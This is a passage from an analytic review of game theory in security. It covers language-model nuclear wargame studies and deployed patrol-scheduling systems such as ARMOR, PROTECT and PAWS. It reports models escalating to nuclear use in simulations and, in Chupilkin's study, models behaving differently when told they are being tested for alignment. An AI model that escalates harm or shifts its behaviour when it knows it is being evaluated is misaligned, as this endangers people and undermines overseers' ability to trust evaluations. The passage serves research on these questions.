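| Games in which it crossed the threshold of nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |

At least one side crossed that threshold in 95 per cent of games. A model that was losing might fight less hard, but no model chose any of the eight concessions in all 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

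The figure of 95 per cent probably overstates how often the models decided to fire nuclear weapons. Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that only threaten to destroy cities. The counts also include accidents. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident raised it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a scenario where the model was warned in its briefing that the side that struck first would probably survive.

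Setting a deadline reversed GPT-5.2's results. Without one, the model usually announced restraint, kept its word and lost. Its game against itself ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won three-quarters of its games against the other models. Payne's explanation is that OpenAI's training on human ratings, which favoured harmless answers, raised the model's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out.

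Payne also suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint to surprise its opponents, but the main example doesn't fully support this. In a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, but it had announced exactly that campaign. The accident rule then turned the campaign into an all-out attack.

The reversal rests on few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all of them among the eight with deadlines. If deadlines had no effect, six wins would all fall among those eight about 3 per cent of the time. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the others. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

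### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring gives another reason for the lack of concessions. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap. If the two actions have ranks a and b, the first side gains roughly

k(a − b),

where k is positive. Whatever the opponent does, a higher action gains more ground. (Payne softened this in two ways. Threats against cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, and fighting wore down both armies.) If both sides make the same concession, neither gains anything. The drone game had a cell in which both states held back and earned 3 each, but this contest has no equivalent. Territory is zero-sum, and peace has no value of its own. The models didn't see the formula, but they saw the balance of territory every turn, and most of the briefings warned that weakness or delay would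 bring disaster.

The deadline matters for a similar reason. Suppose a leader is behind on the last turn, so restraint means certain defeat. A nuclear strike wins with probability w and otherwise leads to mutual destruction. If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and mutual destruction −L, striking is better when

w − (1 − w)L > 0, or w > L/(1 + L).

A leader who considers destruction nine times as bad as victory is good should strike only if the chance of winning is above 0.9. But if defeat is as bad as destruction, a failed strike leaves the leader no worse off than defeat would, so any chance of winning is enough. Payne's regime-survival briefing comes close to this case, since it describes defeat as the end of the nation's independence and adds that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may therefore have done what the payoffs in its briefing implied, rather than abandoned its restraint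 under pressure.

### Training text or the goal of the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training text, which they argue contains a great deal about coercion, deterrence and the logic of nuclear war, and relatively little about how leaders back down. If they are right, a model will tend to escalate in any game it plays.

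In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and expected the same result. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

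League and Dawson therefore propose that escalation comes from the goal of the game rather than the model's disposition. They caution that they ran each version only a few times. Their design also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's players had assigned goals and a menu of actions, and they say they don't know which difference mattered.

Both explanations could be true. A model's choices might depend on both the goal in its briefing and the tendencies it learned in training, with the tendencies mattering most where the goal leaves the choice open. Several other studies vary one of the two while holding the other roughly constant.

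### The same goal in another language

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the goal fixed and changed the language. The model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, that a launch wins at once, and that Beta can't retaliate. It doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs of each combination. Two versions of Claude recommended a launch in the following percentages of runs:

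| Alpha's position | Sonnet 4.6, English | Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Opus 4.6, English | Opus 4.6, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97 | 90 | 90 | 43 |
| Level with Beta | 93 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Winning easily | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Touchent describes a launch as the optimal move in every case. But when Alpha is winning easily, it will win with or without a launch, so the model has to decide on grounds other than winning. Sonnet's answers depended heavily on the language in that case, but almost not at all when a launch was the only way to win. In Japanese, Opus chose to lose more often than it chose to launch, which shows that a trained tendency can also override the goal of winning.

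To check whether the translation was responsible, Touchent gave Sonnet the English prompt for the easy win and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. This is good evidence that something Sonnet learned in training affects its choice even when the goal stays the same. Touchent's suggestion that Japanese writing reflects the memory of the atomic bombings is plausible but harder to test, since outsiders can't inspect the training text. Adding the instruction to write out all reasoning in English had an effect of similar size, raising the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

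Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, with its rate in the easy-win scenario falling from 53 to 13 per cent. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect. Four of these launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and scenario, so they pursued the goal of winning by launching even where a win did not require it.

Models also differ in whom they attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) recorded the targets that three models chose in 90 simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Expected harm to civilians rose for all three models as the conflicts went on. The differences between models must come from how developers built and trained them, but they don't show that writing about strategy is the cause.

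### Thousands of questions with no game to win

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, models answer questions about scenarios instead of playing against an opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, added sentences to raise the pressure, and asked eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In an escalation scenario, the model recommends no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

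The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's tournament, so the choice of models can't fully explain the contrast.

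The gap between Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's figure is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of whole games and the second a share of single decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. Much of the gap would still remain, and possible explanations are an opponent who retaliates, a deadline, or an instruction that rewards winning.

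Alarming language by itself seems to be a weaker explanation. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Changing the country had a larger effect. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the question did not include those doctrines, so the models took payoffs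 from their training text based on the country's name alone.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs of the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. Nobody set the probabilities of these answers for a strategic purpose, as a guard would when randomising against an attacker who is watching.

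### Turning the escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

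| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, much as τ controls how randomly an agent picks each action in log-linear learning. Lowering the temperature cut the escalation score by almost half without changing the model's goal or what it had learned in training. So a good part of this model's escalation came from chance, a cause missing from the debate over whether training text or goals lead to escalation.

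The most effective instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. It told each nation to think privately about de-escalation before acting, and nuclear actions then disappeared. This supports League and Dawson, because the instruction in effect gave the nations a new goal. Describing research on escalation to the model, without giving it a goal, had very little effect.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model, and they acknowledge that the simulation does not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. An agent that handles a crisis well could receive the same score as one that gives in to every demand. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's open-ended games that would have scored well in this simulation, but it lost all four of those games against other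 models.

A wargame at George Mason University also shows how strongly the scoring in a prompt can shape behaviour. In November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries, as Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary*. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt told ChatGPT to weigh Russia's priorities and penalised escalation. Over five turns, ChatGPT kept up pressure without starting open conflict or making a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.

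The attachés and outside experts recognised many of these tactics as Russian, but some found the player too logical and measured. Wolfe says the likely reasons are that the penalty rewarded caution and that models trained on a broad range of text tend to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. These reasons match the two sides of the dispute, but the second is almost the opposite of Panda and Reddie's explanation. If the training text can explain both nuclear escalation and excessive caution, it is of little use for prediction until someone specifies which text matters and when.

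### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers can test the effect of the goal by changing the briefing, but to test the effect of training text they have to change the training. They could make three copies of one open model, train the first further on invented histories of crises that ended in compromise, train the second on invented histories in which coercion succeeded, and leave the third unchanged. Højmark and colleagues used a similar method to change what models believed about their graders.

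Each copy would then play the same crisis with no goal, with the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and with the goal of doing so while avoiding nuclear war. In half the games, the copies would choose actions from a menu, and in the other half they would describe their actions freely, because League and Dawson changed that too. All the copies should face the same scripted opponent. If two copies played each other, one aggressive move could provoke the next, and a small difference in disposition would look large.

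If only the goal matters, all three copies should stay out of nuclear war when they have no assigned goal and escalate when told to get their way. If only the training text matters, the copies should differ whatever the goal, even when they have none. Touchent's results suggest that both matter, and that the copies differ most where the goal leaves the choice open.

By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing nuclear use in 20 per cent of games from use in 50 per cent would take about 40 games for each of the 18 combinations, or 720 in total. That is many more than League and Dawson or Payne ran, but feasible. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, planned 3,840 games covering every combination of eight models, three languages, four kinds of introductory text and two versions of Russia's role. Researchers would also have to stop the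 models from recalling how a real dispute turned out. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) does this by moving the quarrel between Turkey and Greece over the eastern Mediterranean to a fictional Cerulean Sea.

### Whether to use such wargames at all

Supporters begin with the weaknesses of human wargames. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls conventional games costly and opaque, and argues that giving more people access to AI tools would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. League and Dawson add that most wargames presented as analytic have too few runs and controls to support statistical conclusions. They also expect AI systems to inform real decisions soon, and want them in wargames so that planners can see how AI-informed decision processes perform under stress. Payne sees simulation as a way to explore how crises develop, but doesn't propose that models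 make nuclear decisions. Payne's condition is that researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. Wolfe thought the strongest result was that ChatGPT's moves forced hard choices on the allies and divided them, which could make such a player useful for testing an alliance's cohesion.

Critics doubt that the results mean what they appear to. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the wargame is safe to use, which others can check. The main worry is that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. This was true of Rivera and colleagues' design, whereas Payne used fixed rules to determine outcomes. The failures Matlin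 lists include umpiring that nobody can inspect, rulings that themselves escalate the crisis, and a lack of strategic imagination. Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test language-model agents that might influence decisions, and doesn't accept good performance as proof of safety.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that a model is the wrong kind of player. People bring grudges, preferences and imperfect memories to a wargame, which helps it resemble a real conflict. They also understand that the ultimate point is to survive, while a model looks for the best way to complete its task. Cohen adds that professional designers usually care more about how the players reached their decisions than about who won.

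These positions differ less than they seem to. Matlin accepts the stress tests that League and Dawson want, and no study here has met Payne's condition about calibration. They disagree mainly over using a model to stand in for a foreign government. The George Mason exercise only weakly supports that use, because its experts could judge only whether the moves looked Russian, and several thought important features of Russian behaviour were missing.

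### Assigning payoffs to a language-model agent

Even carefully measured payoffs may apply only under the conditions of the test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The questions covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. From the answers, Chupilkin could estimate how much weight each model gave to each factor, which is roughly what an analyst needs to write down a payoff function.

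Half the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". It lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3 and made all 20 models less willing to fight. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties came first for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, rather than because they all gave more weight to civilian casualties. Chupilkin doesn't interpret this as deception. But an analyst who estimated a model's payoffs in an openly announced safety test would have the wrong numbers for the same model in use, as Højmark and colleagues' work on reward-seeking also suggests.

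The studies point to two difficulties for a designer. The first is that an instruction such as "resolve the dispute on your terms" ranks victory above defeat but doesn't specify the harm a war would do, the value of a stalemate, or the chance of disaster worth accepting to avoid a loss. The model has to fill these in from its training, and the language, the country's name or a mention of testing can change what it fills in. A designer can reduce the problem by writing down the missing payoffs, especially the harm a war would do and the value of a peace that neither side wins.

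The second difficulty is that the model may not act on the payoff table even when it is complete. In Japanese, Opus usually declined to launch even though the prompt showed that only a launch would win. Many people would welcome that choice, but it means an analyst can't reliably predict the model's behavior by calculating an equilibrium from the prompt's payoffs. The analyst has to measure the agent's policy in the language, role and time limits of its actual use, over enough runs to reveal rare choices, and measure it again when the developer updates the model.

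A designer can guard against the worst outcomes without relying on payoffs, by using an ordinary program to block certain actions whatever the model chooses. The accidents in Payne's simulations are a reason to set that limit well below the outcome the designer fears. GPT-5.2 twice chose actions short of all-out nuclear war, but accidents escalated both to that level.

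## Field evidence: deployed security schedules and military trials

Since 2007, airport police, the US Coast Guard and park rangers have used game-theoretic plans against real opponents. In the best-known systems, a program computes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and draws a random schedule from it, which people then carry out. Most public information about the results comes from the researchers who built the systems, some of whom wrote jointly with the agencies that used them.

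### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have more entry roads and terminals than they can watch. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to decide when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints. In November they also began using it to plan the routes of dog patrols through the terminals.

The payoffs came from long consultations with airport security experts. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the experts tied the payoffs to how many people an attack might kill, using data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times of day. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues), the payoffs also depended on the attacker's capability and on the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls in heavy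 traffic. The game isn't zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity.

The police don't know whether they face a terrorist, a drug smuggler or a petty criminal, so ARMOR gives each type of attacker its own payoffs. If type l turns up with probability p_l, the program looks for

max over x of Σ_l p_l u_l(x, y_l(x)),

where x is the police's mixed strategy, y_l(x) is type l's best response to it, and u_l is the police's payoff against that type. The largest game for the dog patrols had 784 possible deployments. With four types of attacker, ARMOR solved such games within 80 seconds, whereas an older method could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

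Suppose the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the other two. The program might give the pair A and B a probability of 70 per cent and each other pair 15 per cent, then draw a pair for each time slot. Officers with new intelligence can force or forbid a checkpoint, and the program warns them if this would distort the probabilities too much. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers did not change the schedules. Officers had been less happy with an early version for the dog patrols that dictated every move.

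Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that gives every deployment the same probability. On one Friday, three dog teams under ARMOR had an expected payoff of 1.37, while six teams under the uniform schedule had −1.47. The researchers calculated both figures with ARMOR's own payoffs and attacker model, under which its schedule is optimal by construction. The comparison shows how much ARMOR's unequal probabilities help if the experts' payoffs are right.

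Taylor and colleagues tested how errors in the payoffs would affect the schedules by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the one for two checkpoints changed slightly. This is a fairly mild test because it changed the police's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that, in games with one type of attacker, the best schedule at fixed posts depends mainly on the attacker's payoffs, which are the ones the police know least about. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

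Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) varied the mix of attackers in a later account, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The odds for two checkpoints did not change as the share of one attacker type rose from 10 to 90 per cent, but such schedules can also change abruptly. Suppose terrorists gain 3 from site A and 1 from site B, smugglers gain 1 from A and 3 from B, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The best schedule guards A three nights in four when terrorists are more than half of all attackers, and one night in four when they are fewer. A planner who tested only mixes with 55 to 95 per cent terrorists would miss this switch.

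The record at the checkpoints is harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 that turned up firearms, including one with 22 guns. Perrault and colleagues say that the police seized noticeably more guns and drugs after they adopted ARMOR, and went on using it for ten years. Before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint a day, left it there all day, and moved it in a fixed sequence that anybody could learn. ARMOR moved checkpoints during the day, but a larger budget also let the police run several at once, and more checkpoints would probably have found more guns under any schedule.

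### Rare attacks and invisible deterrence

Terrorist attacks on any one airport are too rare for attack counts there to show whether a security schedule works. Suppose an airport suffers one attack every ten years on average, and a new schedule halves the rate. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference would take a combined 450 years or so of records from airports with the schedule and as many from airports without it.

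Smuggling is common enough to measure, but the number of smugglers caught can mislead because a good schedule also discourages people from trying. Suppose 20 smugglers a month try to get through and the police catch a fifth of them, so 16 succeed. A better schedule doubles the chance of being caught, and half the smugglers give up. The police still catch 4 a month, but only 6 now succeed. Measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how many people planned an attack and dropped the idea.

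A control group would help with some of this, but Taylor and colleagues judged that switching ARMOR on and off on different days would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. Mock attacks are dangerous unless the guards are warned, and warning them makes the test unrealistic. The researchers also wanted to check whether arrests at checkpoints rose while arrests by other means stayed flat, but the police treated those figures as sensitive.

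Researchers also tested ARMOR's schedules in laboratory experiments, where volunteers played pirates-and-treasure games based on attacks on the airport's terminals and earned money for doing well. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones in every condition, whether or not the volunteers could observe the defence. This is better evidence than the calculated payoffs because real people chose the attacks. However, the volunteers were not terrorists, and the experimenters had set their payoffs.

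### Coast Guard patrols and attackers who err

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a system for scheduling patrol boats, in Boston in April 2011. It chose Boston as the test port partly for its relatively simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York followed in early 2012, and then Los Angeles and Long Beach.

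*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Boston game was built. Contract risk analysts assigned each target a value based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. The designers treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity. They first planned routes between individual targets, but this required hundreds of travel times and the crews saw it as micromanagement, so the designers grouped the targets into nine patrol areas. The schedule also assigns the crew an activity in each area. A longer activity has a better chance of stopping an attack but leaves less time for other areas.

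PROTECT's main novelty was its model of the attacker. ARMOR assumes that an attacker always picks the best target, but PROTECT assumes a quantal response, which allows for mistakes. The probability of an attack on target i is

q_i = exp(λG_i(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(λG_j(x_j)),

where x_i is the coverage at target i and G_i(x_i) is what the attacker expects to gain there. This is the log-linear formula with λ in place of 1/τ, so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. If one target is worth 1 more than another, the attacker is 1.6 times as likely to choose it at λ = 0.5, 4.5 times at λ = 1.5, and 55 times at λ = 4.

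Nobody could estimate λ from past attacks on Boston. An and colleagues found that attackers behaved almost randomly when λ was 0.5 and nearly always chose one target when it was 4. Coast Guard experts in terrorist behaviour advised them to allow for a broad range. The researchers chose 1.5, which gave the best average result against attackers whose λ values were spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.

In simulations, PROTECT's schedule did better throughout this range than a schedule designed for perfectly rational attackers. The ranking must reverse if the attacker is rational enough and crews follow the schedule exactly, because in a zero-sum game the schedule for rational attackers has the best worst-case result. But crews deviate from their schedules. When An and colleagues let each target's coverage differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2, PROTECT's schedule did better at every value of λ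 they tried, up to 6.

The contest over sites worth 3 and 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the guard's real frequency at site A is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the plan, and a perfectly rational attacker notices. A defender who aims for the equilibrium frequency of 0.75 loses either 0.85 or 1.05 a night, an average of 0.95. One who aims for 0.82, the best reply to a mildly erratic attacker in the earlier example, loses 0.92 or 0.84, an average of 0.88. At the equilibrium both sites are equally attractive to the attacker, so any shortfall at the more valuable one adds heavily to the defender's loss.

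The evidence that people behave this way comes from laboratory experiments. An and colleagues rely on an experiment by Rong Yang and co-workers, in which quantal response predicted people's choices in security games better than competing models. Kraus (2016) gives related evidence from negotiation in *Human-Agent Decision-making*. In a simulated fishing dispute, an agent that followed its equilibrium strategy never softened its offers, which frustrated the people negotiating with it, and the talks often ended without agreement. In another bargaining game, people outscored the equilibrium agents, and an agent that had learned to predict people outscored both. Negotiation is general-sum, so a person's mistake can hurt both sides, whereas an equilibrium player in a zero-sum patrol game only misses the chance to exploit the mistake.

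The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after PROTECT. Earlier patrols followed a weekly pattern, with most visits on the fifth day and few on the second, and did not consistently favour the most valuable areas. Under PROTECT, the second-day dip disappeared and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. A team of mock attackers, who studied the port from the viewpoint of people linked to al-Qaeda, also judged that deterrence had improved.

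Crews reported more illicit activity after the new schedule was introduced, even though no boats had been added. But the mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedule may not explain the whole increase. The data show convincingly that patrols became less predictable, but they are much weaker evidence of how attackers behaved.

Officials also had to learn that random schedules leave gaps. One user complained that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If each patrol is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, the chance that 60 patrols all miss a given hour is (23/24)^60, or about 8 per cent, so on average about two of the 24 hours will go unused. Deliberately filling these gaps would have made the schedule easier to predict.

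### Ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion is a far better test bed for security schedules than terrorism because it happens all day. The Los Angeles Metro had no barriers, carried about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million in fares. A system called TRUSTS planned random routes for the officers who checked tickets.

The first version failed because interruptions put officers off schedule. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) report in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* that this happened in four of five trials. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train, and the rest of the schedule no longer matched the officer's location. Even small risks accumulate over a patrol. If each of ten steps has an independent 10 per cent chance of going wrong, only about 35 per cent of patrols finish as planned.

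The researchers replaced the fixed list with a policy that specifies the officers' next move for every place and time they might be in. They modeled interruptions with a Markov decision process, a Markov game with a single player and chance. Officers carried the policy on a smartphone and used it to get a new route after a delay.

*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled comparison of a game-theoretic patrol policy with a uniformly random schedule. A team of two officers patrolled a line of 22 stations for up to two hours on each of 21 weekdays, following the game-theoretic policy on some days and the random schedule on the others. They could adjust the random schedule in real time using their own knowledge of the situation.

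| Schedule | Days | Evaders caught per 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic policy | 11 | 15.52 |
| Uniform random, adjusted by officers | 10 | 9.55 |

Officers following the game-theoretic policy caught 63 per cent more evaders, a statistically significant difference. This is the strongest field result for any of these systems, since it has a comparison group and hundreds of captures. It is less clear how much of the gain came from game theory. The policy favoured some stations and trains over others and included instructions for what to do after a delay. A simple rule that sent officers to the busiest stations might have produced some of the same benefit, but the experiment did not test one. Evaders also had only a few weeks to notice the patrols and adapt, so the trial was a weak test of whether the policy would still work once they had. Counting captures has the same weakness as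 counting smugglers stopped at an airport, since a schedule that deterred more people might catch fewer.

The same researchers organised a counter-terrorism exercise in which 80 security officers, in 23 teams, protected ten stations. For the first three hours the officers patrolled on schedules written by people, and for the next three on game-theoretic ones. Observers at the stations rated security every half hour on twelve statements, and the second session scored higher on all but one. However, the officers had already had three hours of practice when the second session began, and the exercise had no real or mock attackers, so it did not measure how often attacks would succeed.

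### Snares in Uganda

Wildlife patrols provide far more data than airports do, but rangers are spread much more thinly. At one point, 60 rangers covered nearly 4,000 square kilometres of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, where rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses records of these finds to predict where poachers will strike and plans patrols accordingly.

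Its first model of poachers, which had done well in the laboratory, used the same behavioural approach as quantal response. It scored each square kilometre with a weighted sum of features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. Perrault and colleagues say that this only partly worked on real data from Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda. Rangers found poaching in very few squares, and a square without a recorded snare might contain one they had missed. A later version made better predictions by grouping the data by how hard the rangers had searched, training a separate classifier for each level of effort and combining the results.

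In a first field test, rangers visited two areas of the park that the model rated as high-risk but that they had rarely patrolled. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91 per cent of earlier months. Rangers then visited 27 areas in an eight-month test and found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the predicted risk was high as where it was low.

These numbers are impressive, but they evaluate only the machine-learning predictions. The game-theoretic part takes those predictions as given and chooses routes that start and end at a patrol post and maximise the expected number of snares found. Patrols that followed PAWS routes in Malaysia found signs of people and animals, but Perrault and colleagues don't compare them with ordinary patrols there. The harder question is where poachers go once rangers start visiting the predicted hotspots, since poachers,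 unlike snares, try to avoid rangers.

The same group has worked out how conservation drones could deter poachers by flashing a light to warn that rangers may be coming. Poachers will ignore the light if it is a bluff too often. Suppose a ranger is nearby a quarter of the time, and a poacher gains 1 if left alone and loses 2 if caught. Without signals, the poacher stays, because the expected gain is 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4. If the drone always flashes when a ranger is nearby and bluffs just under two-thirds of the time otherwise, a ranger is nearby for slightly more than one-third of the flashes, and the poacher does better to flee when the light flashes. Poachers then leave almost three-quarters of the time. The evidence so far comes from simulations, which assume that the drone never misses a poacher.

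### Dogfights and wargames

Military trials have made more use of learned agents. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in gun duels. An agent from Heron Systems, trained by reinforcement learning, won the tournament and then won all five duels against an experienced F-16 pilot. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which real sensors could not provide.

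Five duels are enough to show that the agent was good, but a pilot who wins 45 per cent of duels would still lose five in a row about one time in twenty. The human pilot also had little chance in five duels to look for the kind of weakness that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo.

DARPA then had learned agents fly a real aircraft in 2023. The X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. When DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, it said the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say which side had won. The flights are evidence that such an agent can fly safely near another aircraft, but the public cannot judge how well it fought.

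The US military also wants computer opponents for planning whole operations. A call for proposals on G2Xchange, a government contracting site, is for an engine that computes approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information. The engine should learn by self-play in detailed simulators, without assuming anything about enemy tactics. It must scale from a single air fight to operations with thousands of units, run on ordinary workstations, and have a usable plan ready whenever a commander stops the computation.

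The call's "paramount evaluation criterion" is the ability to defeat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in exercises. Beating them would show that the engine is strong against the kind of opponents the military already has, but not that its plans are close to an equilibrium, which the call requires. KataGo's strength against professionals did not show that its play was close to an equilibrium either. A better test would freeze the engine's strategy and give the red team time and its own training algorithm to find the best response.

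Commanders must also be able to understand why the engine recommends a plan, so the call rules out a single large neural network and requires plans made of modular parts that fit military doctrine. This should make mistakes easier to spot. But it also limits the strategies the engine can consider, and an enemy who ignores doctrine may easily exploit an equilibrium among doctrinal plans. The call also requires the game to be zero-sum, which is open to Dalkey's objection that war outside tactical engagements usually isn't.

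A public trial of one such system has just begun. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that US Marines and other service members will play against an AI developed by Strategy Robot. Tuomas Sandholm, whose group built a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, founded the company. The games take place online in a commercial wargame, Command Professional Edition, and involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so no results are available yet.

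The Marine Corps says that the AI follows no script and adjusts its strategy during a game. Players will have a language model to help them review their games and find their own mistakes. If they can play repeatedly and compare notes, four months is long enough for some of them to find the AI's mistakes too. The most informative result would be the change in the same players' win rate from December to March, because total wins and losses would mostly reflect who applied.

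### From human opponents to learned ones

The security deployments used hand-specified plans against human adversaries. They show that agencies can obtain payoffs from experts, compute a schedule and persuade officers to follow it, and that these schedules are less predictable than those people produce unaided. A drone team could use the same methods to choose its patrol routes.

Jamming will interrupt drones' plans, as citations interrupted the officers' plans in the fare-inspection trial, so a drone needs a policy for whatever position it is left in. The Los Angeles model treated interruptions as chance events with known probabilities, which is reasonable on a railway. But an enemy can choose when to jam, and a designer who treated jamming as chance would commit the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat a strategic opponent as part of nature.

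The models of human error transfer less well to AI agents. A quantal-response parameter λ chosen for terrorists doesn't describe a learned attacker, which may have trained against a copy of the schedule millions of times and make very few of the mistakes the model assumes. It also doesn't describe a language-model agent, whose choices can depend on the wording of its prompt. The minimax schedule is the safer starting point against an opponent of unknown type, with some allowance for errors in execution.

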